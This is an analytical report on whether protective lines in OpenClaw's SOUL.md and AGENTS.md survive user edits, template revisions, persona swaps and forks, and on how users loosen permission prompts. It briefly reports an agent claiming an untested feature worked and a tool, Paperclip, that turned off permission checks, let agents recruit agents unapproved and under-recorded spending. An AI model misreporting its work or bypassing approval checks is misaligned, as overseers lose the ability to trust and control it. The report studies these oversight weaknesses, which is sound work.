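Cai and colleagues surveyed 99 developers who use such rules. About 78% said they change rules to correct the AI's errors, typically by adding a new prohibition rather than editing an existing rule. An operator whose agent posts something embarrassing would presumably also add a line, such as "never post about my employer", and leave the stock text unchanged.

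The endowment account of defaults predicts this pattern. Chakrabarti's alternative explanation is that people forget why an instruction is there. Adding a rule is easy, but deleting one safely requires knowing what would go wrong without it. The file seldom includes the original reason, and in Zarzycki's census, 74.0% of directives came with no stated reason.

Chakrabarti tested this by following 247,694 instructions through their files' histories. If people mainly deleted rules that had gone out of date, an instruction's risk of deletion should rise with age. It fell instead. The best-fitting curve was

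chance of deletion = 0.072 × exp(−0.222 × *a*),

where *a* is the number of commits to the file since the instruction first appeared. The chance is about 5.8% at the first later commit and 0.8% at the tenth. Multiplying the chances of surviving each commit gives 74.5%, the estimated share of instructions that nobody would ever delete individually.

That estimate leaves out wholesale rewrites, which Chakrabarti defines as commits that remove at least three quarters of a file's instructions. These rewrites caused 67.2% of all disappearances. An instruction is therefore much more likely to disappear because a developer starts over than because a developer considers it and rejects it. When both kinds of loss are counted, about half of the tracked instructions were gone by the end of the recorded histories. After a rewrite, files started to grow again, and some of the new instructions restated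 ones that the rewrite had removed.

Developers also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people deleted them. The forgetting theory can explain this, because an author is more likely to remember what a rule was for. By the same logic, an operator should be fairly unlikely to delete individual rules written by a framework's maintainers, having never known the reasons for them. But the finding is a correlation from coding projects, and the operator of a personal agent may feel freer to delete a stranger's text than a member of a software team would.

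### The values developers write down

Most of the text in instruction files is about building, testing and organizing code. Treude, Baltes and Cheong searched GitHub and the web for instruction files that also cover ethics. They inspected 25 repositories and published excerpts from six in *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents* (2026).

One of the six, a recipe website, instructs the agent to keep "the human in the loop", take accountability for changes and be transparent. Treude and colleagues doubt that an agent could tell from this what to do differently. The file for a collection of GitHub Copilot resources is more specific. It lists names from different cultures, such as John Smith and Lakshmi Patel, and directs the agent to check whether people with the same qualifications get different outcomes. Home Assistant, a home automation project, asks for non-discriminatory language that non-native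 English speakers can follow.

Another project tells its agent to avoid "moral lectures or unsolicited opinions." OpenClaw's SOUL.md template encourages the agent to have opinions, so an operator who preferred the other project's approach would have to change the default.

Treude and colleagues searched for ethical guidance and selected the clearest cases. Their examples show that some developers write such guidance, but can't be used to estimate how many do.

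Broader studies have measured related subjects. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found security instructions in 14.8% of files. Zarzycki used a language model to apply the same categories to a sample of more popular projects and estimated 28%, after correcting for the model's tendency to assign too many labels. He also found a few rules close to rules about honesty. Among files with rules on writing tests, 4.9% prohibit the agent from skipping, weakening or deleting tests.

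Developers disagree most visibly about whether an agent should disclose its part in the work. Zarzycki found that 7.4% of files with rules on commit messages forbid crediting the AI, while 3.5% require it. For pull-request descriptions, 5.7% require disclosure and 1.9% forbid it. No shipped default could suit all of these projects, and whichever one a maintainer chose would apply to everyone without their own rule.

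Some guidance on behavior also spreads from a common source. Zarzycki found the same guidelines for coding agents in 32 instruction sets. These projects did not write the text, but they did choose to include it, whereas OpenClaw's operators do not choose to include SOUL.md.

### Edits by agents and other software

Coding agents, rather than developers, may have written some of the changes to instruction files. Several agents can add a signature or a co-author line to their commits, and Zarzycki found one of these marks on 24.5% of the 106,279 commits that touched instruction files. Of all instruction sets, 2,163 (36.4%) had at least one marked edit after creation, which is about 45% of the sets that had changed.

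These figures miss some of the agents' work, because many tools don't mark their commits and some projects forbid such marks. They also depend heavily on one company's product, Claude, whose mark appeared in 88.0% of projects with any marked commits in their recent history. A mark doesn't show who chose the words. A developer may have dictated the exact rule, or may have asked the agent to "update the instructions" and accepted the result unread.

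Other software writes to these files too. The development server of Next.js, a toolkit for building websites, inserts a block warning the model that Next.js may differ from what it learned in training. Zarzycki found this block in 44 sets and similar ones from other tools in 49 more. If a tool adds its block after the file is created and someone commits the change, the history records another edit, which has added default text to the file.

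Chakrabarti's experiment suggests what models do when they maintain instructions themselves. One model kept a list of instructions for another model, whose task had hidden requirements, such as a set number of sentences. After each round, the first model received only vague complaints, such as that the number of sentences was wrong, and could then add or delete instructions.

After 15 rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5's lists were 1.68 times as long as the reference lists, and Claude Opus 5's were 6.72 times as long. Opus's longer lists met only slightly more of the requirements, 45.3% against 40.9%. Haiku's lists nearly stopped growing when it could leave notes about why it had added each instruction and read them in later rounds. After 51 rounds, its lists were 1.4% longer than the reference with notes and 211.3% longer without them.

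A model that tends to accumulate rules would probably leave most of a shipped value file in place. But these models were trying to satisfy hidden requirements rather than express a personality, and nobody had told them to delete rules. OpenClaw's ready-made prompt for rewriting SOUL.md does include instructions to delete text.

Even the initial setup of a personal agent may not involve a person. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page from Bau Lab at Northeastern University, describes an agent called Flux that was first set up in a conversation with another agent. A changed SOUL.md may therefore contain choices that no human made.

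### Why an edited file can still carry its defaults

The generated files in the census provide direct evidence that shipped text can survive editing. Zarzycki could recognize these files only because the generator's text was still there in October 2026, and 82.4% of them had changed since creation. In roughly 780 projects, then, someone had edited the file and left at least part of the generated text alone. (Projects where someone deleted that text don't show up in this group, so the figure can't reveal how often it survives.)

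The edit rate therefore has to be combined with the chance that an editor keeps a given line. Suppose that a share *e* of operators edit the file and a share *r* of those editors keep the line. Operators who never edit it make up 1 − *e* of the total, and all of them still have the line. Adding the editors who keep it gives

share of agents with the line = (1 − *e*) + *e* × *r*.

With *e* = 0.8, which is close to Zarzycki's figure, and *r* = 0.9, the result is

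0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92.

So 92% of agents would still run with the line even though four in five operators had edited the file. *r* is hypothetical, because nobody has measured how many editors keep a protective line in SOUL.md. *e* comes from coding projects and may be quite wrong for personal agents.

The result changes a good deal with other values:

| Editors who keep the line | If 20% of operators edit | If 50% edit | If 80% edit |
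|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| 74.5% | 95% | 87% | 80% |
| 90% | 98% | 95% | 92% |

The middle row uses Chakrabarti's estimate for individual deletions, the closest figure to a measured value of *r*. The estimate is only a rough substitute because it applies to the average instruction in a coding project and excludes rewrites.

Rewrites could lower *r* considerably. In Chakrabarti's data, about a third of repositories had at least one rewrite. Suppose a third of the people who edit SOUL.md replace the whole file with text that lacks the line, and 95% of the other editors keep it. Then *r* is about 0.63, and with *e* = 0.8 the line survives in about 71% of agents. Its survival could therefore depend more on how many people rewrite the file than on how many make small changes.

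OpenClaw's agent adds a vibe line to SOUL.md after the first conversation. If every operator completed that conversation, *e* would equal 1, but all the protective lines could still be in place.

Each line also has its own *r*, which is probably lower for style lines than for protective ones. Someone might weaken a protective line rather than delete it, for example by changing "ask before posting" to "use judgment before posting," and a researcher would have to decide whether that counts as keeping it. The experiments on obedience also found that a line that stays in the file may still fail to change what the agent does.

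### The missing figure for SOUL.md

No published study measures how many operators edit SOUL.md, and popular guides contradict each other. According to OpenClaw MCP How-to's *OpenClaw SOUL.md*, "Most OpenClaw users never edit their SOUL.md." MarketMai's *The Ultimate OpenClaw SOUL.md Guide* calls the file "the #1 thing people customize." Neither gives data or explains how its author would know. MarketMai also sells SOUL.md templates, so it has an interest in making customization sound normal.

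SOUL.md could be the most customized part of OpenClaw even if most operators never edit it. Both claims would be true if, for example, 15% of operators edited SOUL.md and fewer edited anything else.

The coding studies are not a reliable guide to how often people edit SOUL.md, because they cover only instruction files that someone chose to have. In Zarzycki's census, nearly three quarters of the repositories had no AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the main folder. The 4,860 sets that had changed after creation come to about 21% of all the repositories, but that is not a fair estimate for SOUL.md either, because many of the other repositories presumably don't use coding agents. Every OpenClaw workspace normally starts with a SOUL.md, even if its user would never have created an instruction file, so the edit rate for SOUL.md should be lower than the census's 81.8%.

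Coding projects also give people more reasons to edit instruction files. A wrong build command fails immediately, several contributors may notice it, and the project keeps changing. A personal agent usually has one operator, and a weak protective instruction seldom causes a visible problem.

Other features of OpenClaw could raise the edit rate. SOUL.md is short, it affects the tone of every reply, and both the operator and the agent can change it. OpenClaw's manual recommends editing it if the agent sounds "bland, hedgy, or weirdly corporate." That advice should lead to more edits to the style lines than to the protective ones, which would mean a high *e* together with a high *r*.

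Some of the guides' other advice could lead operators to delete protective lines. OpenClaw MCP How-to recommends deleting any rule that has not affected the agent's behavior in two weeks. A rule about unrequested public actions could easily go two weeks without applying, so an operator who followed this advice would delete it before it was ever needed. The same guide offers a starter file that forbids sending messages to external services without confirmation. An operator who pasted it in would replace OpenClaw's default line with a stricter one.

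OpenClaw's maintainers could measure both *e* and *r* without collecting anyone's private text. With the operator's permission, the software could compare SOUL.md with its original template one month and six months after setup. It would report only whether the file had changed and which protective lines remained. Ideally, it would also record whether the operator or the agent made each change, which the public histories of coding projects can't reliably show.

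## What users say they adjust

No count of edits to SOUL.md is available, so the closest substitute is what OpenClaw users write about their own agents. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 73,093 Reddit posts to find out what mattered to these users and which part of the agent each concern was about. The paper uses "value" to mean something a person considers important in life, such as privacy or saving money, rather than a tendency in the agent's behavior.

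### Collecting and coding the posts

The researchers searched Reddit for OpenClaw and two of its earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot, and collected about 1.1 million posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026. A language model screened these for first-hand accounts of using OpenClaw, or trying to, and kept 187,479. GPT-5 mini then chose one excerpt from each post and labeled the main value at stake, the part of the agent involved, and whether the value was "met" or "not met." It also labeled any consequence the user reported, such as a large bill. The researchers excluded posts that lacked any of the three main labels.

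The model could choose from 21 values. Twelve came from a list by Batya Friedman and colleagues, who developed value sensitive design, an approach to accounting for human values throughout a technology's development. Ma and colleagues added nine more, including affordability and meaningful human control, after reading a sample of posts.

Six people working in pairs checked the model's labels on 400 posts. The model agreed with them on 94% of values, 90% of agent parts and 99% of the met or not-met labels. Its true accuracy is probably lower, because the checkers saw the model's labels before choosing their own, and the researchers had used the same 400 posts to refine the coding rules. The model also seems weaker on rare values. Its F1 score, which combines how many of its labels were right with how many of the true cases it found, was only 0.64 out of 1 when rare and common values counted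 equally. The results for cost, which comes up often, are therefore more trustworthy than those for informed consent.

### Cost, access and approval

Ma and colleagues sorted the values into six groups. For each part of the agent, they compared the share of each group's posts that were about it with the share among all posts. For example, 46.5% of the posts on Bounded Reach were about what the agent could access, 5.7 times the share among all posts (8.2%).

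| Value group | What it concerns | A subject that stood out | Values met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Operation | The user's own goals and peace of mind while the agent works | Changes to files and data (2.3 times its usual share) | 77.3% |
| Reviewability | Seeing, approving and answering for what the agent does | Approval and intervention (9.2 times) | 53.9% |
| Affordable Operation | Money and computing resources | What a task consumes (4.2 times) | 47.9% |
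| Dependable Operation | Whether the agent keeps working and users can repair it | Error handling (3.7 times) | 46.9% |
| Bounded Reach | What the agent may access and who controls that | Access to files, accounts and networks (5.7 times) | 44.4% |
| Equitable Access | Who can use the agent at all | Installation and login (3.9 times) | 42.8% |

The researchers conclude that, relative to how often each subject comes up, users' values mostly concern operating conditions, which are the limits a user can set on the agent's work, such as what it may spend, what it may access and when it must ask permission. In absolute terms, cost, setup, access, approval and activity records account for about 38% of the posts, and the underlying model for another 26%.

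Some of the pattern also comes from the coding scheme. Affordability and the category for what a task consumes both concern money, and the model assigned both labels from the same excerpt, so they were almost certain to appear together.

Under the coding rules, a value counted as not met if the user felt it was under threat or asked for something OpenClaw lacked, so the last column doesn't show how often OpenClaw caused harm. One user was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools," which describes a worry rather than an incident. Posts about autonomy, by contrast, often described something the agent had already done for the user.

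### Few posts about personality text

System prompts, personas and role instructions make up the part of the agent closest to a value file. This part ranked seventeenth of 18 by number of posts, just below planning, which had 493, so at most 0.7% of the posts were mainly about it.

Some posts about value files were probably counted in other categories, because each post got only one label and rules about approval had their own categories. One user kept a rule that "nothing sends without a human," which could be a line in SOUL.md or an enforced setting. Another said they had a rule called "Verify before asserting" because the agent had reported an untested feature as working. Most developers in Cai and colleagues' survey also described adding rules after mistakes.

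The small number of posts is very weak evidence about how many people edit SOUL.md. People who change a line and like the result have little reason to post about it, and people who have never opened the file have no edits to report. The number of posts might be about the same whether 5% or 50% of operators had edited theirs.

The Reddit posts also come only from people who adopted OpenClaw in its first months and chose to write about it in public. The researchers had no stable author identifiers, so they could not tell how many different people wrote the posts. A few posts may be advertising. Two of the published excerpts praise the same product, Run Lobster, one for cutting eight hours of weekly work to 45 minutes and the other as a welcome alternative after three failed installations. The coding rules excluded generic promotion, but an advertisement written as a personal story could have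 gotten through.

### Changing the model instead of its behavior

The users Ma and colleagues discuss tended to respond to OpenClaw's failures by changing which model ran rather than how it behaved. One planned to replace a Qwen model with Gemma, and to try a cloud service if Gemma also fell short. Others kept the agent but expected less of it. This finding comes from a close reading of 240 excerpts, 40 of them about dependability, so it doesn't show what percentage of users responded this way. The failures were also mostly ones a better model might fix, such as an agent that kept planning and never acted. A user who disliked the agent's priorities might have edited its instructions instead.

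Changing the model is also simple. According to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), OpenClaw stores the choice of model in its main settings file, openclaw.json, so a user can switch models without opening SOUL.md.

Switching models can change an agent's values even when its value file stays the same, because models differ widely on some values, as Dong and colleagues found. Someone who switches to save money may therefore end up with an agent that has noticeably different priorities.

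### Shipping narrow access

Several users objected to how much access OpenClaw allowed by default. One wrote that its gateway, the part that receives messages, accepted connections from any network address, so anyone who found the computer's address could control the agent. This user listed four protections that operators had to add themselves, including a sandbox and a list of forbidden tools. Ma and colleagues relied on users' accounts and did not test such claims. Other users limited the agent's access before giving it any work, for instance by running it on a rented server, away from their own files.

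Ma and colleagues propose that OpenClaw ship with narrow access and let users widen it. When a user grants more access, the software would show what the agent could reach, so widening it would be a deliberate decision. They point out that researchers already restrict agents this way in test environments, but people who install the agent don't get these restrictions. They acknowledge that their data don't show that a narrower default would have prevented an incident. Most of the risks in these posts were about access that users had granted, not damage they had suffered.

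Research on default effects supports the proposal for a narrow default, since many people would presumably leave it alone. It would protect those who need little from their agent. But the posts on autonomy suggest that people who want more would keep running into the limit and quickly widen or remove it. One user, for example, was arranging a phone number and a debit card for their agent.

### What happens to a strict default

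For a long time, the default settings in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the figure was over 40% by 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to intervening when something looks wrong. But people who go on to use the product 750 times may have been more willing to trust it from the start, so the figures don't show how much any one person changed.

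According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules let any Python program run, for example, which is nearly as broad as allowing everything.

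Even users who still saw the prompts approved 97% of them. Most of the requests were probably harmless, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. They seem to have read plans more critically than requests to run commands.

Surveys of developers suggest that much of this approval is habit. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found in a survey of 203 developers that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved some type of action without looking closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 practitioners about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, about a fifth approved them by default, and a third had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn software makers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

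Some people keep strict limits. In the same survey, 22.4% refused to give blanket permission, and 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. By contrast, OpenClaw's stock AGENTS.md suggests that the agent check email several times a day. The respondents were software practitioners who were asked about coding agents, so they may feel differently about a personal assistant, but no single default would suit both them and the user with the debit card.

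It is less clear how much harm the loosening causes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the user had switched on automatic approval for everything in 80 of them (28%). A quarter of Claude Code sessions start with the same setting. If the agents in these reports ran that way about as often overall, the reports are weak evidence that automatic approval made accidents more likely.

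An experiment by Anthropic suggests why permission prompts may protect people so little. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, an automated check that blocks actions it classifies as risky, stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product.

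In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, except for users who had already set a different default. OpenClaw's maintainers can't improve existing copies of SOUL.md this way.

### Why loosening a permission is easier than rewriting a value

A permission prompt interrupts the user's work and includes an option to stop further interruptions. The user doesn't have to find the setting or think of a better one, because "don't ask again" is in the prompt and works immediately. SOUL.md has no such shortcut, and the model may not follow a line the user adds to it.

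Heavier use makes approval prompts more annoying. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that one instruction from an expert typically set off about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. If every action needed approval, the expert would answer more than twice as many prompts per instruction.

A default that costs money can be just as noticeable. One Reddit user found they had been "paying Sonnet rates for 48 heartbeats a day," or one every 30 minutes, the default interval in the version of OpenClaw that Shapira and colleagues tested. The user had presumably never chosen the interval, but noticed it because of the bill. No similar charge draws users' attention to the protective lines in SOUL.md.

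Setup also draws attention to style. Pirch and colleagues found that other agents like OpenClaw also start by asking about name and manner. Users therefore learn early that they can change how the agent talks, but not necessarily that they can change its limits.

Permission prompts mostly push users to loosen limits, and nothing interrupts users to suggest tightening them. Ma and colleagues propose reducing this pressure by having an approval last as long as the agent stays within what the user agreed to, and by sending requests through the chat the user already has open. One user in their data was running OpenClaw on a machine without a screen, where the approval windows never appeared.

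Asking people to set rules in advance may not solve the problem either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. People who could set standing rules mostly chose "ask," which postponed the decision. Their rules blocked fewer overreaching actions than case-by-case approval or an automated reviewer did. If OpenClaw's setup asked operators about limits, many might likewise answer "ask me first" and then approve whatever the agent proposed.

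Users might consider a request based on SOUL.md more carefully than a permission prompt. If the agent asks in a chat message whether it should publish a blog post, the question is closer to the plans that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the time than to a prompt to approve a shell command. No study has measured how OpenClaw users respond to such questions.

Turning off permission prompts also makes the value file more important. If the prompts are off and no other limit is enforced, the model's training and its instruction files determine whether the agent asks before posting publicly. The operator may have turned off the prompts without ever reading those files.

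## Whether protective lines survive copying, forking and rewriting

People other than the operator can also change the protective lines in SOUL.md. OpenClaw's maintainers revise the template, other projects copy it into their own code, and websites offer ready-made replacements. Most operators' files are private, but the templates and many copies of them are public, so anyone can compare these line by line.

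### The template and its copies

On 20 December 2025, when OpenClaw was still called Clawdis, Steinberger's AGENTS.md template had a section headed "Safety defaults", which began with a rule against sending out secrets or private data. Less than eight hours later, he rewrote the templates to give new agents more personality. In his commit message, he described the new SOUL.md as "Philosophy over bullet points" and did not mention safety. The "Safety defaults" heading is still in AGENTS.default.md, an optional file that OpenClaw's manual shows operators how to copy over AGENTS.md. One of its rules forbids destructive commands unless the user explicitly asks for them.

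By early 2026, *SOUL.md* had four lines under the heading Boundaries. A copy on a third party's documentation site still has this wording, as does RustyClaw, a reimplementation of OpenClaw in the programming language Rust. The four lines are identical in both, and according to a comment in RustyClaw's *soul.rs*, its text is modeled on OpenClaw's template.

OpenClaw's maintainers have since revised the template at least twice. The intermediate version is shorter but keeps all four boundaries, while the current version changes three of them. The order is clear from the wording, because the intermediate version combines the old boundaries with shortened sentences that also appear in the current one.

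CoClaw, a coding assistant for the VS Code editor, has a file with a similar name and purpose but different text. CoClaw's *Identity & Profile* describes this file, SOUL.json, as having four fields: name, role, instructions and tone.

| Subject | Early 2026 template | Intermediate version | Current template | RustyClaw | CoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | "Private things stay private. Period." | Same | "Don't leak private things into shared or public spaces." | As in early 2026 | None |
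| When to ask | "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." | Same | "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for." | As in early 2026 | None |
| External actions in general | Be careful with emails, tweets and anything public | Same | Removed | As in early 2026 | None |
| Messages | "Never send half-baked replies to messaging surfaces." | Same | Same | As in early 2026 | None |
| Group chats | Be careful, because the agent is not the user's voice | Same | Speak as yourself unless the user asks for a message on their behalf | As in early 2026 | None |
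| The user's trust | Don't make the user regret giving access | Removed | Removed | As in early 2026 | None |
| Edits to SOUL.md | Tell the user | Same | Same | As in early 2026 | None |

The first revision cut a reminder of why care matters but kept the specific rules. The aim may have been to save tokens, since a shorter SOUL.md uses fewer of them. OpenClaw (2026) trimmed its built-in prompt for that reason in a May beta, while keeping the personality guidance for GPT-5.

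RustyClaw's author kept all the limits and added a section on learning, under which the agent should admit its mistakes and write them down. The text is part of RustyClaw's own code, so OpenClaw's later revisions didn't affect it. The port still ships a protective line that OpenClaw has dropped, but it would also have missed any improvement.

CoClaw's default instructions tell the assistant to use its stored memories when relevant and to "be concise and helpful." Rules about tweets and group chats would have little use in a code editor, but a line about private information would still make sense because the assistant remembers past conversations. Users can add one in the instructions field, although neither of CoClaw's two example personas includes a limit of this kind.

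### From "when in doubt" to "nobody asked for"

In early 2026, an agent was supposed to ask when it was in doubt. The second revision changed the trigger to the absence of a request.

| | The agent is in doubt | The agent is confident |
|---|---|---|
| The user requested the action | Old: ask. New: go ahead | Old: go ahead carefully. New: go ahead |
| Nobody requested it | Old: ask. New: check first | Old: go ahead carefully. New: check first |

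The new wording no longer covers doubts about a requested action. Suppose a user says "send Sam the draft contract" and the address book has two Sams. Under the old rule, the agent should ask which one. Under the new text, it should do what it is asked "fully", and under the preceding entry, it should try to find answers itself before asking. A well-trained model might still ask, and nothing in the new file forbids it.

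The new rule is stricter for an agent that is confident and acts on its own initiative. The old rule applied only when the agent had doubts, so only the general advice to be careful applied to an agent convinced that a blog post would help its user. Under the new rule, that agent should check first. This is an improvement because a model that misjudges a situation may well be sure of itself.

Because the line in SOUL.md uses the word "nobody," it doesn't literally apply when a stranger in a group chat asks the agent to email a file. OpenClaw's current AGENTS.md covers this case by requiring the agent to ask before public or outbound actions "the user did not request." It also rules out sharing private data with people the user didn't name as recipients, even in a private message to one person, which the new privacy line misses because such a message is neither a shared nor a public space.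 Someone who copies only SOUL.md into another project loses both of these corrections.

OpenClaw's manual gives no date or reason for the change, and different copies of the manual have different wording. The public code repository is a better source for the date because it stores every edit with a time and usually a message. Willison (2026) used that history to date each of the project's renamings to the second. The release notes are less useful. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026) lists 70 documentation changes under maintenance work, and none is an edit to SOUL.md. But the release had 17,675 changes, and an edit to a template could easily be in another list. It is only safe to say that the maintainers changed the rule at some point in 2026.

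The most likely reason is consistency with the rest of OpenClaw. The built-in prompt already treats a requested action as authorized, and the current AGENTS.md lets the agent freely send emails and posts that the user asked for. Someone who writes "tell Anna I'm running late" doesn't want to have to confirm the message. Asking fewer needless questions might also make people pay more attention to the ones that remain, given how readily Claude Code users approved permission prompts.

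### Which agents get the new wording

SOUL.md is a seeded file, so ordinarily only new workspaces get the current text. OpenClaw's release notes state that setup preserves existing instruction and identity files, and OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1* (2026) describes longer setup paths as preserving them too. The main exception is when an operator copies the templates into the workspace by hand with the commands in OpenClaw's manual, which overwrite any files already there.

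Two agents on the same version of OpenClaw can therefore have different rules. One installed in February may still have the instruction to ask when in doubt, while one installed in December doesn't. The older agent also gets the newer built-in prompt with each update, so its context contains both that instruction and a statement that requested actions need no further permission, neither of which its operator wrote.

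This protects existing agents from a weaker default but keeps them from getting a stronger one. It also complicates research, because two studies of OpenClaw's "default SOUL.md" may have tested different rules.

Updates can reach existing agents through enforced settings. According to the notes for the same May beta, the default policy on destructive actions by some migrated plugins changed to "enabled", which apparently allows the plugins to take such actions. The change preserved explicit refusals, so it affected operators who had never chosen a setting.

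### The prompt that deletes corporate rules

"The Molty prompt", a rewriting prompt in OpenClaw's manual, can remove a protective line more quickly. The course provider Panaversity also teaches the prompt and describes it as a personality upgrade that circulates in the OpenClaw community.

Six of the prompt's eight instructions are about the agent's manner: have strong opinions, skip stock openings, be brief, allow humor, allow swearing and add a set line about being good company at 2 a.m. Another encourages the agent to warn the user before they do something dumb, which gives the user some protection. The remaining one is to delete every rule that sounds corporate or could appear in an employee handbook. None of the eight adds a limit on what the agent may do.

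The maintainers probably meant corporate language rather than corporate rules. Their examples of bad lines, such as "maintain professionalism at all times", are all about manner, and the same manual page lists boundaries as something that belongs in SOUL.md. But the user pastes only the prompt, so the model doesn't see any of this.

The handbook test would remove most of the current limits, including the one on private information, if it were applied to content. If it were applied to tone, it might keep "Private things stay private. Period.", because few handbooks would use that wording. The newer line, "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for", sounds more like a policy, so the revision may have made the rule easier to delete.

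The prompt names only SOUL.md, so the similar rules in AGENTS.md should remain, and the agent would still be instructed to ask before making unrequested posts after the rewrite. A researcher could easily measure how often each model deletes the lines in SOUL.md by running the prompt on 100 fresh copies of the template and counting which lines remain. The margin of error would be at most about ten percentage points for each model. Repeating the test with an added sentence such as "keep every rule about privacy and permission" would show whether a small correction to the prompt is enough.

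### Replacing the whole file

Persona catalogues let people swap one character for another in a single step. ClawHub, the registry of OpenClaw add-ons, hosts one that adds a `/soul` command for browsing, previewing and applying personas. ClawHub's *Soul Search* (2026) reports that an automated safety review passed the add-on but raised two concerns. Applying a persona changes SOUL.md for later sessions, and the add-on downloads its list from a web address whose contents can change at any time. The text a user applies may therefore differ from the text they previewed. The add-on backs up the old file and has a command to restore it, but a user who likes the new tone may not notice that a rule is missing.

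Rewriting a template to give an agent a different character can remove protective lines. The "business operator" template, sold as part of a guide called the OpenClaw Playbook, starts with "You're not a chatbot. You're an operator." It keeps three headings from OpenClaw's early template in slightly altered form, on being resourceful, having opinions and earning trust. The original entry on trust also advised care with emails, tweets and anything public. The Playbook's version, "Earn trust through competence, not words", omits that advice, and the rest of the template covers message length and format. The Playbook also offers separate AGENTS.md templates, so a buyer who installs both files might get limits from AGENTS.md.

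Replacing both SOUL.md and AGENTS.md is riskier than replacing one, because OpenClaw's templates put nearly the same protective rules in each. The marketplace Molt Mart offers a "deep work" persona that users install by copying new versions of both files into the workspace, which overwrites any existing ones. Below the copy command, Molt Mart advises people who already have these files to merge the contents or make backups first. This applies to nearly everyone, since OpenClaw normally creates both files during setup. A user who runs the command right away loses both copies of the rule about asking. Sub-agents lose the rule too, because they get their rules from AGENTS.md.

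Some personas add protection. Molt Mart also lists the Gatekeeper, which sorts every action into one of three risk levels and includes confirmation rules, ten worked examples and an editable risk table. According to the listing, risky, unconfirmed actions are the most common complaint about agents in real use, but it includes no data to support this. The product had no reviews. On ClawHub, the AI Persona OS package combines ready-made characters with password rules and defenses against prompt injection.

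These examples can't show how often personas drop limits, but the catalogues are public, so a researcher could count how many personas have a rule about privacy, a rule about unrequested actions, or neither. Download figures would then show whether people prefer personas with such rules.

### Moving to another framework

An operator who moves from OpenClaw to Hermes Agent may leave some protections behind. Nous Research says the import brings over SOUL.md, but copying AGENTS.md is optional. The two files were written to work together in OpenClaw, so a Hermes agent may get the personality and shorter set of limits in SOUL.md without AGENTS.md's Red Lines on destructive actions.

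Permitted commands also carry over to the new framework, so an approval that someone clicked months earlier in the old one can still apply. Lists of permitted contacts, such as the people allowed to message the agent on Telegram, carry over too.

A protective line can also stay in its file without reaching the model. An April beta from OpenClaw (2026) added a setting that keeps all workspace files out of the prompt, for agents that get their instructions some other way. Msty's *Workspace Profile Files* describes a similar switch. When it is off, the agent software can detect SOUL.md but doesn't load it. An operator therefore can't tell from reading the file whether the model receives its rules.

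### A tool that changes another tool's default

The same thing can happen to enforced settings when one program starts another. Paperclip is free software that organizes agents, including Claude Code and OpenClaw, into teams with assigned roles. ClawBeat's *How to Lock Down Paperclip Before Your AI Agents Touch Real Work* (2026) includes an AI-written summary of tests that the publication Implicator ran in September 2026. Paperclip launched Claude Code agents with their permission prompts off by default. New agents could also recruit more agents without approval until the user turned on a setting that required it. In one test, Paperclip recorded $5.00 of use under a $1.00 budget as zero.

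Claude Code's own default is stricter. A flag turns off all permission prompts, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as unsafe in most situations. If Paperclip uses the flag, its agents run without the prompts or auto mode's check for risky actions.

Paperclip's developers had a practical reason to avoid permission prompts. Its agents run on a schedule, often unattended, so an agent that stops to ask at 3 a.m. waits until morning. But the developers could have avoided this delay with a sandbox or an automated check. In its README, the introductory page of a code project, Paperclip advertises governance "out of the box" and budgets that slow agents down when the money runs out. A user who read this would reasonably expect tighter control than Claude Code provides on its own.

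Implicator tested one version, and Paperclip's developers can change these defaults in an update. The results still show a weakness in relying on any single program's settings. Claude Code's maintainers chose a cautious default and the user left it alone, but the agent ran without it, with no change needed to CLAUDE.md or SOUL.md, because Paperclip's developers had chosen a different default.

### Enforced settings in forks

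OpenClaw's rule for unknown senders is an enforced setting that people can loosen only on purpose. When a stranger sends the agent a direct message, the software replies with a short pairing code and does not process the message. The operator can approve the sender by running a command that contains the code, which adds the sender to a stored list of permitted contacts. Until then, the model never receives the stranger's messages, so a cleverly worded one can't make it ignore the rule.

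To open the agent to everyone, the operator has to set the message policy to "open" and add an asterisk, meaning anyone, to the list of permitted senders. A diagnostic command, `openclaw doctor`, reports risky settings.

Forks, which are separately maintained copies of a project's code, seem to keep this rule. The README of an early OpenClaw fork with 14,841 recorded changes describes pairing as the default on eight messaging services. A much later fork with 80,789 recorded changes has a shorter README that describes the same default. A renamed copy of OpenClaw still recommends the diagnostic command.

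This is weak evidence, because a README can stay the same after someone changes the code. The first two forks also had no stars on GitHub, so they may be personal copies that nobody has developed further. A fork starts with all of the original code, so a protection stays unless the fork's owner removes it. To test a fork, someone would only need to message its agent from an unknown account and see whether it replies with a code.

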